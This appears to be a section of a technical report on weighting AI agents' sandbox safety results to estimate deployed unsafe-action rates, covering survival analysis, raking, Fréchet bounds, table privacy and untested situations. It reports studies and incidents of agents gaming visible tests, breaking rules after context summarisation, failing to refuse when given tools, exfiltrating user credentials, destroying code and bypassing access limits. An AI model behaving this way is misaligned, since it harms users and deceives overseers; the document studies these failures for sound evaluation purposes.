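Most sandboxes limit the number of steps, and a run that reaches the limit without an unsafe action might have had one if it had continued. Statisticians call such a run censored. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, handles censored runs by calculating the risk at each step from only the runs still going at that step.

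Suppose a sandbox gives a random half of its 1,000 runs a limit of 50 calls and the other half a limit of 100:

| Calls | Runs at start | Unsafe | Finished safely | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 1,000 | 10 | 590 | 200 |
| 51–100 | 200 | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Counting 16 unsafe runs in 1,000 gives 1.6%, but this treats all the runs that were cut off at 50 calls as if they would have stayed safe. In fact 40% of runs were still going after call 50, and 3% of those that could continue became unsafe. The rate by call 100 is therefore

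1.0% + 0.40 × 3% = 2.2%

The Kaplan–Meier method, the most common form of survival analysis, multiplies the chances of staying safe in each period. If the developer treats runs that finished safely as censored too, the estimated risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 4.0%. This is roughly the risk of a session that lasts all 100 calls, which is too high for the average session because most sessions finish earlier. The Aalen–Johansen method, which Bouke recommends for agents, treats finishing, stopping safely and acting unsafely as competing ways for a run to end, and gives the 2.2% in this example.

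Both methods assume that the cut-off is unrelated to how risky the run was at that point. A call limit chosen in advance satisfies this assumption. RealClawBench's 600-second limit might not if a developer measures session length in calls, because runs with slow commands reach the limit after fewer calls and may carry a different risk. A supervisor who stops runs that look dangerous clearly violates the assumption.

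Bouke also gives a formula for the case in which the risks are constant. If e is the chance per call of an unsafe action, f the chance per call of finishing or stopping safely, and K the limit, then

session rate = e / (e + f) × [1 − (1 − e − f)ᴷ]

If the risk per call (e) is 0.02% and the chance of stopping after each call (f) is 5%, the session rate is 0.40% without a call limit and 0.26% with a limit of 20 calls. Doubling f to 10% halves the unlimited rate to 0.20%. An agent that stops sooner can have a lower session rate with the same risk per call.

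An agent that knows its limit may also act differently as the limit approaches. Estimates from that sandbox are still valid for deployments with the same limit, but they may not apply to deployments with a different one.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs of a simple test. At each of 20 steps, an agent either took a small reward, which ended the run, or waited for a larger one. They treated runs that reached the end as censored and fitted the model

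log( hₜ / (1 − hₜ) ) = αₜ + effects of the model and test conditions

where hₜ is the chance of taking the reward at step t after waiting until then. Each step has its own αₜ, so the risk can rise or fall freely. About 6% of runs ended at the first step, compared with an average of less than 0.7% at each later step. Part of this drop may come from mixing patient and impatient models. Taking a reward early is not unsafe, but a developer could use the same model for the first unsafe action and then predict the risk for each session length in deployment.

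Published safety tests rarely contain enough information to weight results by session length and tool use. Of the 102 agent evaluations that Bouke audited, 79 did not distinguish running out of steps from failure, 58 did not record safe stopping, and 90 did not report whether the agent knew its limit. They used 17 different counting units, from tool calls to minutes. None released everything needed to estimate the competing risks.

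### Measurements of length and tool use

Experiments in which the researchers set the session length or the tools give the clearest evidence, because the agent's behaviour cannot affect those settings. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with limits of 4 and 10 turns, while another model pressed the agent to act unsafely. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% with the 4-turn limit to 49.4% with the 10-turn limit. In scenarios designed to test instability over long tasks, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%.

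The overall increase is much smaller than a constant risk per turn would produce. An unsafe rate of 43.3% in four turns corresponds to a risk of about 13% per turn, which would produce an unsafe rate of roughly 76% in ten turns. The observed increase implies a risk of only about 2% for each extra turn. Some runs ended before the limit, and the scenarios most likely to go wrong probably did so early, so the smaller increase does not prove that agents become safer as they continue. In a separate analysis of 170 unsafe runs, 93 had their first unsafe action within two turns.

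Giving a model a longer context, or more text to keep track of, has no consistent effect on how often it refuses harmful requests. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of irrelevant text to such requests in *When Refusals Fail*. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell substantially from about 80%. Grok 4 Fast also became unable to complete even harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not mean it did more damage. A single adjustment for context length would therefore be wrong for at least one of these models.

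In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) varied the number of turns and the number of tools. With 20 extra tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke its rules. Across the models, failures increased with the amount of text but not with the turn number itself. The rules concerned formatting, and Gamage did not test whether safety rules weaken at the same rate. If they do, the number of tools loaded before a session could be a better weighting variable than the number of turns.

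Simply making tools available can also increase unsafe behaviour. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests about images, with and without tools such as zooming and text recognition. With the tools, the share of requests that the models failed to refuse rose for every model, by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

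Takehi and colleagues also counted the models' tool calls. Failures were close to zero in runs with no calls and increased with one, two, and three or more. This pattern is much harder to interpret, because a model that refuses immediately has no reason to call a tool. Repeating the original request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%, which suggests that accumulated tool output has some effect. For weighting, though, a developer should use the 5.7-point comparison rather than the call counts.

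*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) made a similar comparison using identical prompts and rules. Bouke reports that the violation rate reached 85% with tools and was 0% with text alone. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since an agent without tools cannot carry out a prohibited action.

The kind of tool an agent uses may matter more than the number of tools. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) analysed 357 runs of 2 to 25 steps, tracking what data each agent had read and which tools it had used. In communication tasks, agents that had reached even a mild level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% whatever level of risk the agent had reached. The labelling rules could not check whether an email contained private data, so the figure for communication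 may be too high.

When their model of risk per step pooled all tasks, agents at the mild level appeared more likely to cause a violation within five steps than agents at the critical level (46.3% against 29.5%). The order was reversed because mild-risk steps came disproportionately from communication tasks. Within each type of task, higher levels carried higher risk, as expected, so weighting by risk level alone would have given the most weight to the wrong steps.

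Task size is another useful measure that the agent cannot change. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. A higher score on the visible tests is a sign that agents are satisfying the tests without doing the work properly. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so a developer would still need other features. Step limits can hide this kind of behaviour, since several attempts to cheat the tests in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) took 30 to 40 steps or more.

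Safety results change most with session length when an agent's software summarises old messages to save space. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model did so while the full history was available, but after summarisation they broke the rule in 30% of runs. All of these violations occurred when the summary had dropped the rule, and the rate in those cases was 38%. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) likewise found a loss-of-control rate of zero with the full history or a faithful summary, and 87% when the summary left out the restrictions.

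The risk therefore depends less on the number of steps than on whether the software has summarised the history and what the summary removed. Chen cites reports of software that summarises after as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, and a short sandbox run may never get that long. To test this, a developer can use the deployed software's own summarisation settings and fill the history with ordinary work before the risky request arrives. The developer can then weight the results by the share of real requests that come after a summary.

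## When only separate totals are known

Post-stratification requires the share of deployment in every cell, but providers usually publish only marginal totals, which give the share of each feature separately. Anthropic, for example, gives the share of tool calls that involve a human and the share that appear irreversible, but not how many of the seemingly irreversible calls involved no human. Many joint distributions, which give the share of every combination of features, fit the same marginal totals and can imply very different unsafe-action rates.

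### An example with two features

Suppose a developer sorts sessions by length and by whether the agent can write files or only read them. To keep the example simple, assume that the task alone determines the length. The sandbox has 1,000 runs of each combination, with these invented unsafe-action rates per session:

| | Read-only | Write access |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Long | 0.5% | 8% |

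The raw rate is 2.3% of sessions. In deployment, 20% of sessions are long and 30% have write access. Let t be the share of sessions that are long and also have write access. Every row and column must add up to its published total, so t determines the other three shares:

| | Read-only | Write access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% + t | 30% − t | 80% |
| Long | 20% − t | t | 20% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

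Multiplying each share by its unsafe-action rate and adding the results gives

overall rate = 0.30% + 7.1% × t

If length and access are independent, long and short sessions are equally likely to have write access. Then t is 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, and the overall rate is about 0.73%. But the totals are also consistent with much lower and higher values of t:

| Long sessions with write access | t | Overall unsafe-action rate |
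|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.30% |
| 30% (independent) | 6% | 0.73% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.01% |
| All | 20% | 1.72% |

The highest rate is nearly six times the lowest. The agent and the published totals are the same in every row.

The multiplier of 7.1% is 8 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1, which measures how much more dangerous the two features are together than if their effects simply added up. If long sessions with write access had a rate of 0.9%, the multiplier would be zero and the totals alone would give the exact answer. The joint distribution matters only when features interact. They often do in safety work, since a long session gives an agent more chances to misuse whatever access it has.

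With more features, the totals leave much more unknown. The earlier combination of task type, session length, access and human approval has 240 cells, so describing their shares takes 239 independent numbers. The four sets of marginal totals provide only 15.

### Raking step by step

Raking adjusts the sandbox's table until it matches all the marginal totals. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published the method in 1940, and pollsters still use it. The paper on *balance* (2023), a Python package for weighting samples, suggests it when only the marginal totals are available. According to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), Korean election pollsters may use either raking or weighting by cell.

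Suppose the developer's sandbox favours write access, with 10% of runs in long, read-only sessions and 30% in each of the other three combinations. The first step multiplies the weights of short sessions by 80/60 and those of long sessions by 20/40, so that the proportions of short and long sessions match deployment. The second step adjusts the weights for access in the same way. This moves the length proportions slightly away from those in deployment, so the developer repeats both steps until the weights barely change.

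| Step | Short, read-only | Short, write | Long, read-only | Long, write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 30% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Match length | 40% | 40% | 5% | 15% |
| Match access | 62.2% | 21.8% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Match length again | 59.2% | 20.8% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Match access again | 60.1% | 20.1% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Final result | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The final shares give an overall rate of 1.01%. Each run's weight is a length factor multiplied by an access factor. Short runs count twice as much as long runs with the same access, and read-only runs count three times as much as write-access runs of the same length.

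These factors cannot change the association between the two features. One measure of that association is the cross-product ratio, the product of the two shares on one diagonal of the table divided by the product of the other two. In the sandbox it is (30 × 30) / (30 × 10) = 3, and after raking it is (60 × 10) / (20 × 10) = 3. Si and Zhou (2019), in *Bayes-raking*, note that raking always preserves these ratios.

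A balanced sandbox, with 25% of runs in each combination, has a ratio of 1. Matching length changes the shares to 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. Matching access then changes them to 56%, 24%, 14% and 6%, which already fits both totals. The overall rate is 0.73%, the same as if the developer had multiplied the totals together. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (2019) calls multiplying the totals "naive post-stratification" because it assumes independence. A developer who rakes a balanced sandbox makes the same assumption and may not notice.

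### Whose association is it?

The association in sandbox data reflects how someone chose the tests, so adding more runs in the same proportions will not bring it closer to the association in deployment. In an opinion survey, the association in the sample is evidence about the population because the respondents come from the population that the pollster wants to describe.

Little and Wu (1991), in *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins*, studied samples drawn from a different population than the target. They showed that raking is the maximum-likelihood method under one model of how the two populations differ. Here, under that model, each cell's true importance weight is a length factor times an access factor. This would hold if the test builder had added extra long tasks and extra write-access tasks separately, but not if the builder had sought out long tasks with write access because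 that combination looked dangerous.

Little and Wu also compared raking with three other methods, each of which is correct under its own model. One treats the sandbox as a random sample of deployment and finds the most likely table with the known totals. Applied to the sandbox above, it puts 12.1% of sessions in the long, write-access cell instead of 10%, which raises the overall rate from 1.01% to 1.16%. In their tests, this method and raking did better than the other two, but neither uses data on which tasks users combine with which permissions in deployment.

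Si and Zhou's method estimates the unknown shares along with their uncertainty. In their simulations, it did better than raking when the table was sparse or the features were strongly related. With large samples it gives the same answer as raking, so it does not correct for an association between features that comes from the sandbox's design.

Strongly related features can also lead raking to give a few runs very large weights. Suppose 49% of sandbox runs are short with few tool calls, 49% are long with many calls, and 1% fall in each of the other two combinations. If 40% of deployment sessions are long and 50% have many calls, at least 10% must be short with many calls. Raking therefore gives the few sandbox runs of that kind a weight of about 10, even though the share of long sessions differs by only 10 points and the share with many calls is the same. If the sandbox had no such runs, raking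 could not add them.

A small change in an estimate after raking is little evidence that the assumed joint distribution is right. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) raked simulated survey panels whose creators had assigned each characteristic independently. The panels' shares had been off by up to 5.4 points, but correcting them changed the main summary measure by only 0.15 points with one answer format and 0.04 with the other. The paper warns that this small change does not validate the independent assignment.

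### Bounds from the totals

Instead of choosing one joint distribution, the developer can calculate the lowest and highest rates that the totals allow. For two features with shares A and B, the share that has both must satisfy

max(0, A + B − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(A, B)

These are the Fréchet bounds, which Dobra, Fienberg and colleagues state in terms of counts in *Confidentiality Protection and Utility for Contingency Table Data*. The upper limit holds because there cannot be more sessions with both features than sessions with the rarer one. The lower limit is above zero only when the two shares add up to more than 100%. If 80% of sessions had write access and 40% were long, at least 20% must have been long sessions with write access.

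The bounds are wide for Anthropic's figures. About 27% of tool calls had no apparent human involvement and 0.8% appeared irreversible, so calls with both traits could make up anywhere from 0% to 0.8% of the total, or between none and about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls in the sample. If the two traits were independent, there would be about 2,200 such calls, but Anthropic's totals are not evidence of independence.

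With more features, the developer can find the range by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. The program finds the lowest and highest values of Σ qₖ aₖ among all sets of cell shares qₖ that are at or above zero and match every published total. An ordinary computer can do this for 240 cells almost instantly. Calculating limits for each cell separately and adding them up would give too wide a range, because the cells cannot all be at their upper limits together.

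The result should include both the range and the assumption behind any single figure. In the example, a developer could write "between 0.30% and 1.72% of sessions, depending on how many long sessions have write access; 0.73% if length and access are independent". If the agent behaves the same way in deployment as in the sandbox, the raw rate of 2.3% is too high, because it is above the entire range.

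More sandbox runs would not narrow this range, which is not a confidence interval and leaves out chance variation in the sandbox rates. With 1,000 runs per cell, the standard error is about 0.09 percentage points at the lower end and 0.19 at the upper end. Extending each end by about two standard errors gives a range of roughly 0.1% to 2.1%.

Averaging over the range requires another assumption, about how likely each value of t is. Treating every value from 0% to 20% as equally likely gives 1.01%, while assuming independence gives 0.73%. A better way to narrow the range is to use evidence about which combinations occur. If long sessions are at least as likely to have write access as short ones, t cannot be below 6%, and the range becomes 0.73% (the independence estimate) to 1.72%.

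### Features that occur together in deployment

Published data suggest that independence is a poor assumption for agents. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, like the overall 73%. Taken at face value, they give a cross-product ratio of about 3.3 between high complexity and the absence of a human. That is close to the ratio of 3 in the raking example, which raised the overall rate from 0.73% to 1.01%. The raking example used a different pair of features, but the comparison shows that an association of this size is plausible.

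Supervision also varies with users' experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also give the agent more complex tasks, which would partly explain the pattern in its API traffic, but it cannot measure users' experience in that traffic. If so, sessions with complex tasks would also tend to have experienced users and no step-by-step approval. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so a session without step-by-step approval may still have someone watching.

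The coding sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues also differ in several ways at once. In 41.1% of them, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code (the code the programmer saved to the project). These sessions used about three times as many tokens per committed line as sessions in which both the programmer and the agent contributed, and introduced about 3.2 times as many security flaws per line. Programmers also kept more of what the agent wrote, which may mean they checked it less carefully. Who wrote the code is partly a result of the session, so it would be a poor weighting variable, but the differences suggest that heavy use, light checking and risky output can occur together.

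A feature may also depend strongly on which agent people use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports on developers who recorded their own use of two coding agents. The software summarised the earlier conversation in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions. It summarises when the history nears the model's limit, so summarised sessions also tend to be long. Combining an overall summarisation rate with an overall distribution of session lengths would miss both connections.

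### A close match on every feature can still be wrong

Checks of whether a test set resembles real use often compare one feature at a time. Lv and colleagues report that RealClawBench closely matches its source on four features taken separately, but they do not report a comparison of the combinations. A test set could match on all four and still pair long sessions with the wrong tasks.

In the two-feature example, suppose no long session in the test set has write access, while every long session in deployment does. In both mixes, 20% of sessions are long and 30% have write access, so the distance is zero on each feature. But the total variation distance between the joint distributions is 0.4, and the unsafe-action rate is 0.30% in the test set and 1.72% in deployment.

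*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compares a set of 129 coding tasks with 14,603 real coding sessions on six axes, including task type, technical domain and user role. The axes have 171 categories in total, which form thousands of combinations, so 129 tasks could not match the full joint distribution. They could still match the joint distribution of two broad features, such as task type and user role, which a developer could check with the same labels.

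### Borrowing the association from real sessions

If a developer has a joint table from another set of real sessions, raking can start from that table instead of the sandbox. Raking it to the provider's totals keeps the association between features found in those sessions. The developer then uses the resulting shares to post-stratify the sandbox results. In the example, a public dataset with a cross-product ratio of 3 would give an estimate of 1.01%. But the ratio may differ among the provider's own users, and a true ratio of 10 would give 1.31%.

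Public datasets can supply some of these tables. The GitHub logs from Richards and colleagues contain complete records, so anyone can cross-tabulate what started each run with how many tool calls followed. A mention in a pull-request comment started 29.5% of runs, and an assigned issue started 18.0%. But nearly all the runs come from one agent that works in the background, so the logs can't be used to measure how step-by-step approval varies with task length. Zhu and colleagues' records contain token counts and timings for 4,265 sessions, but those sessions come from only 43 developers, and the release omits the text needed to sort sessions by task.

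A small sample of the provider's own sessions would be better. If 10% of 400 randomly chosen sessions were long and had write access, the 95% interval for t would be about 7% to 13%. The overall rate would then be between about 0.8% and 1.2%, before allowing for chance variation in the sandbox rates. This is much narrower than 0.30% to 1.72%, and it would require labeling only two features of each session.

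### Which tables to ask for

A two-way table gives the share of every combination of two features. It is most useful when the features interact strongly in the sandbox and the totals leave their overlap very uncertain. Before asking the provider for data, the developer can compare the options by running the linear program with plausible values for each table.

Suppose a third of the sandbox's long runs with write access also had automatic approval, meaning that the agent could act without asking. Their unsafe-action rate was 16%, compared with 4% for the rest, which averages to the 8% used above. Approval made no difference in the other cells. Let 40% of deployment sessions have automatic approval, and let u be the share with all three risky features. Then

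overall rate = 0.30% + 3.1% × t + 12% × u

The next table shows the range for each choice of additional information if 12% of deployment sessions are long and have write access, 10% are long and have automatic approval, and 15% have both write access and automatic approval.

| Information beyond the three totals | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30% | 3.32% | 3.02 |
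| Length by access | 0.67% | 2.11% | 1.44 |
| Length by approval | 0.30% | 2.12% | 1.82 |
| Access by approval | 0.30% | 2.72% | 2.42 |
| All three two-way tables | 0.91% | 1.87% | 0.96 |

The length-by-access table is the most useful of the three, because it more than halves the range and is the only one that raises the lower limit. All three tables together still don't determine u. If the provider released u and the length-by-access table, the developer could calculate the rate exactly without the other two.

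Adding approval also raised the highest possible rate from 1.72% to 3.32%. The two-feature calculation had assumed that a third of long sessions with write access would have automatic approval in deployment, as in the sandbox. Bounds cover only the uncertainty about the features in the table, so a missing feature can put the true rate outside them.

For real agents, the most useful tables are probably task length by access and access by approval, because they show how much damage an agent can do and whether anyone would stop it. A table of task type by access would also help if the sandbox failures are concentrated in a few types of task.

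### Releasing tables without exposing users

Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold detailed tables, since a rare combination might identify a single customer. The bounds that help a developer narrow an unsafe-action rate can also help someone identify a person. Dobra and colleagues explain that statisticians worry most about counts of 1 or 2, and that hiding those counts may not be enough. In one example, a clinical trial sorted 193 patients by centre, status, treatment and response. Three tables, each combining three of these features, would let a reader work out four of the 24 counts in the full table exactly.

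Coarser tables reduce this risk. Only 908 full tables are consistent with the three tables from the trial. If one of those three shows treatment by response without the centre, the number rises to 108,490.

A table of length by access for a large coding agent would be even coarser, and it adds only one number if the marginal totals are already public. In a set of 400,000 sessions, a cell with 6% of use would contain 24,000 sessions. Rounding t to the nearest whole percentage point would change the overall rate in the two-feature example by at most 0.04 points, so the provider could hide small differences with almost no loss of accuracy for the developer.

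The provider should also require a minimum number of customers in each cell, as Anthropic does for its groups of actions, because one company may account for thousands of sessions. If the table's totals are also published, the provider would have to merge a small cell with a neighbour instead of leaving it blank, because readers could work out a single missing value by subtraction.

*Bounds for cell entries in contingency tables induced by fixed marginal totals* (Dobra and Fienberg, 2001) describes another option when a requested table is too revealing. The data holder can simulate a full table that agrees with everything already released, then publish the requested part. For reweighting, this could be worse than a refusal. If the simulation used only the totals already released, the association between features in the published table would be made up, and the developer might mistake it for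 real evidence.

Releasing individual sessions would let outsiders build any table they liked, but it carries more privacy risk. Zhu and colleagues replaced names with consistent pseudonyms and removed all messages and tool output. Even so, a user's coworker might recognise an unusually long session from its date and size, and could then use the pseudonym to find that user's other sessions.

The provider could avoid publishing a joint table by doing the final calculation itself. The developer would send the cell definitions and the sandbox rate aₖ for each cell, and the provider would return only the sum Σ qₖ aₖ. The provider would have to limit the number of requests or add a little random noise to its answers, because a developer could otherwise learn a cell's share by setting that cell's rate to 100% and all the others to zero.

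## Situations the sandbox never contains

Reweighting cannot show how an agent behaves in a situation that has no sandbox runs, even if the developer knows every situation's share of deployment. The developer has to test that situation or state an assumption about it.

### What happens to an empty cell

In the earlier example with four task types, the overall unsafe-action rate was 4.3% of sessions. Configuring software made up 12% of deployment and had an unsafe-action rate of 12%. If the sandbox had no runs of that task, its importance weight, qₖ / pₖ, would be 0.12 / 0, which is undefined. The developer may never see an error, though, because the analysis code calculates weights only for runs that exist. The task would drop out of the sum, and the other three would contribute 1.20 + 1.00 + 0.66 = 2.86 percentage points.

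| Treatment of the missing task | Overall estimate | Rate implied for the missing task |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the sum | 2.86% | 0% |
| Leave it out and rescale the other shares to 100% | 3.25% | 3.25% |
| Test it | 4.30% | 12% |

The self-normalised estimate rescales automatically, so it assumes that the missing sessions behave like the average of the others. Different weights on the remaining runs could produce any figure from 2% to 22%, and the data would not show which was right. Similarly, Huang (2024) argues in *Overlap Violations in External Validity* that in field experiments, neither later adjustment nor more data on the participants can make up for the absence of people who had no chance of taking part.

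Some situations are missing from sandbox results only by chance. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* calls such gaps stochastic, and calls a gap deterministic if the situation could never have occurred. More runs of the same design will eventually fill a stochastic gap. If a situation makes up 0.1% of randomly drawn tasks, going from 1,000 runs to 3,000 cuts the chance that it never appears from 37% to 5%. But a sandbox with no network connection will never contain a session in which the agent emails a real customer. For deterministic gaps, *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) notes that the analyst needs extra assumptions or a narrower target population.

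### Why effective sample size hides the gap

A missing cell can make the effective sample size look better as a share of runs. With 250 runs of each of the four tasks, the effective sample size is 57% of the total. Without the software configuration task, it is 61% of the remaining 750 runs, but the estimate is wrong by more than a point.

Effective sample size can stay high even when the samples miss most of the target distribution. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, studies programs trained to draw random points from a given distribution. One test distribution had eight separate clusters. A program that reproduced one cluster exactly and never visited the others had an effective sample size of about 99% but missed 87% of the distribution. Xu proves that in the ideal case the effective sample size is exactly 100%, however much is missing, because the weights inside the covered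 region are all equal. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) also warns that a large value shows only that the weights are not strongly concentrated.

The average weight is more informative, provided the developer checks it before self-normalisation, which rescales the weights to average 1. In the three-task sandbox the weights are 1.8, 0.75 and 0.09, which average 0.88, the share of deployment that the sandbox covers. When the weights come from a classifier, an average well below 1 could also mean that the classifier is poor. The weights can also be wrong when they average 1, since errors in them can cancel.

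### Finding the gaps

The easiest gap to find is a combination of recorded features with no sandbox runs, such as "data analysis, long session, write access". The developer lists every cell with a deployment share above zero but no sandbox runs, then adds up those shares. If only marginal totals are available, the sum is uncertain. In the earlier two-feature example, a sandbox without long write-access sessions could be missing from 0% to 20% of use. Merging an empty cell with a neighbour removes it from the list but assumes that the two have the same rate.

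The list of cells may also be incomplete, because a sample of real sessions misses rare kinds of use. The Good–Turing rule gives a rough estimate of how much use is missed. If 30 kinds of task appear exactly once in a sample of 1,000 sessions, about 3% of real use probably consists of kinds that the sample does not contain. Xu combines a similar check with a test of whether a search four times as large finds more clusters. Of 60 trial searches, 16 passed both checks, and the estimate of what was missing was accurate for 15 of those. In the remaining case, the original and larger searches had found the same four of eight clusters, so the checks did not detect the other four. Failing such a check is strong evidence of a gap, but passing it is much weaker evidence that there is none.

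Real tasks can have numerical values that the sandbox never reaches, and broad categories can hide this. For example, the longest duration category might be "over 30 minutes". If the sandbox stops every run at 40 minutes and some real tasks take five hours, that category contains sandbox runs but none that resemble those tasks. The developer should compare the largest sandbox value with the full range of real values, using a measure of task size that the agent cannot change.

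Testing a slightly higher time limit gives no information about tasks that need far more time. Lv and colleagues report that their 600-second limit affected only 2.4% of runs, and that a 900-second limit would have raised the average pass rate from 55.8% to just 56.2%. The 600-second limit evidently suits most of their 281 tasks, but a task that needs an hour would fail under either limit.

When sessions are described by many features, a gap may appear only as an unusual combination of ordinary values. The classifier used to estimate importance weights can help find these gaps. If it gives a real session almost no chance of coming from the sandbox, the sandbox may be missing that situation. Someone has to read a sample of these sessions, because the classifier may be reacting to a harmless difference in wording.

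The hardest gaps to find involve a feature that nobody recorded. Suppose the sandbox erases the agent's memory before every run, while 30% of real coding sessions use notes that the agent saved earlier. The coding cell may hold thousands of runs and still cover only 70% of real coding sessions. Persistent memory is absent from every run, so analyzing the runs won't reveal this gap. The same applies to live credentials and real third parties, such as a customer who replies to an email.

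Huang's example is a programme in northern Uganda that gave cash to groups of young adults. Everyone in the experiment had completed a grant application and passed a screening, so they all had at least some initiative. When Huang extended the result to the rest of the region, weighting by age, education and similar features lowered the estimated gain in vocational training from 337 hours to 207. But even with a perfect measure of initiative, Huang could not have learned from the experiment how the grant would affect people with too little initiative to apply.

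A developer has to compare the sandbox and deployment environments, rather than the runs, to find such gaps. One way is to list everything the agent can reach in deployment, and everything that can reach it, and mark whether the sandbox supplies a real version, a simulated one or none. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), which tests updates to personal agents, includes a table of this kind. According to the table, the model saw only simulated terminal output for access to internal services, and handling several users at once was not tested.

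### Test sets that share no category with real use

In the RealClawBench comparison, WebArena and OSWorld shared no category with real OpenClaw sessions, so each had a distance of 1.000 from them. Weighting either test set to match those sessions would give every run a weight of zero, leaving the self-normalised estimate undefined (0/0).

Lv and colleagues explain that this holds under categories designed for OpenClaw and does not mean that the test tasks are unrealistic. A broader category such as "find information" might contain both a website task and a request to search a project's files. The distance would then fall below 1.000 and the formula would give an answer. The accuracy of that answer would depend on whether an agent is equally safe in a browser and at a command line, which the broader category does not establish.

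A total variation distance below 1.000 gives only a minimum for the share of deployment that a test set covers. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a distance of 0.971, so its categories cover at least 2.9% of real sessions, but they could cover nearly all of them if most categories had very few test tasks. The developer has to calculate the covered share separately, by adding up the deployment shares of all cells with at least one run.

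The small distance RealClawBench reports between its tasks and real use can't rule out gaps in features that its categories ignore. Its construction tended to drop or simplify tasks that depended on private services, so a task type could keep its correct share of the benchmark while losing every session that used a live account.

### What existing tests leave out

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in the coverage of 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match the tasks to a US government database of occupations and work activities. Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of work domains (13 of 23 job families) and 85.4% of skills (35 of 41 kinds of activity). A single benchmark covers much less. SWE-bench, for example, covers 13.0% of domains.

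Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues classify 88% and 70% of the work in these fields, respectively, as digital. Outside computing, business and office work, the recorded agent runs include few tasks with more than six steps. A sandbox assembled from these benchmarks might therefore include legal tasks but no long ones.

Wang and colleagues' percentages compare benchmarks with US employment, so they don't give the covered share that reweighting needs, because people do not use agents in proportion to employment. Computing and mathematical jobs make up 7.6% of US employment, while software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The benchmarks' concentration on programming is therefore much less of a problem when measured against current use, though it would matter more as agents spread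 to other professions. Most of the benchmarks also test whether agents can do the work, not whether they do it safely.

Surveys of safety tests point to gaps in the test environments themselves. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) checked ten agent benchmarks against eight properties that a dependable agent platform should have, and found no coverage for six of them. It also notes that single-session tests cannot detect harm that passes from one session to the next. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists memory as a main subject of 7 of the 40 benchmarks it reviews, but the memory tests it describes concern attacks, such as planting false information, rather than failures that need no attacker, such as an agent trusting its own outdated notes. The same review found nine benchmarks on groups of agents working together, but none gave the agents open-ended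 authority in a live environment or a containerised one, which runs real software in isolation.

A newer memory test, *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), covers failures that arise without an attacker. It always gives the agent its complete memory, so it does not test whether the agent retrieves the right entry, and the agent's final actions never reach an outside system. The paper therefore makes no claim about how common these failures are in real use.

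### What incident reports can and cannot show

User reports can reveal situations that no test builder thought of. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 public issue reports about AI coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use. They rated 326 of them high or critical in severity.

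Several of the incidents depended on things that a typical sandbox lacks:

- An agent set up a cloud database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data. The user discovered it six months later, from a bill of $2,400.
- While fixing a login error, an agent searched the user's machine for credentials and sent them to an outside service.
- An agent relied on project notes that were eight days old and proposed deleting working code to rebuild a feature that already existed.

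Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 research papers on the safety of AI-written code, published from 2020 to 2025. The most common failures in the incident reports were breaking an explicit instruction (221 incidents), destroying data or code (134) and bypassing access limits (100). Only two papers covered broken instructions, and none covered the other two failures. SABER and SWE-Misbehavior, both from 2026, have since closed part of that gap by testing for destructive actions during ordinary tasks. The count of papers therefore indicates what researchers had neglected by the end of 2025, and a developer should check which of these incident types the current sandbox covers.

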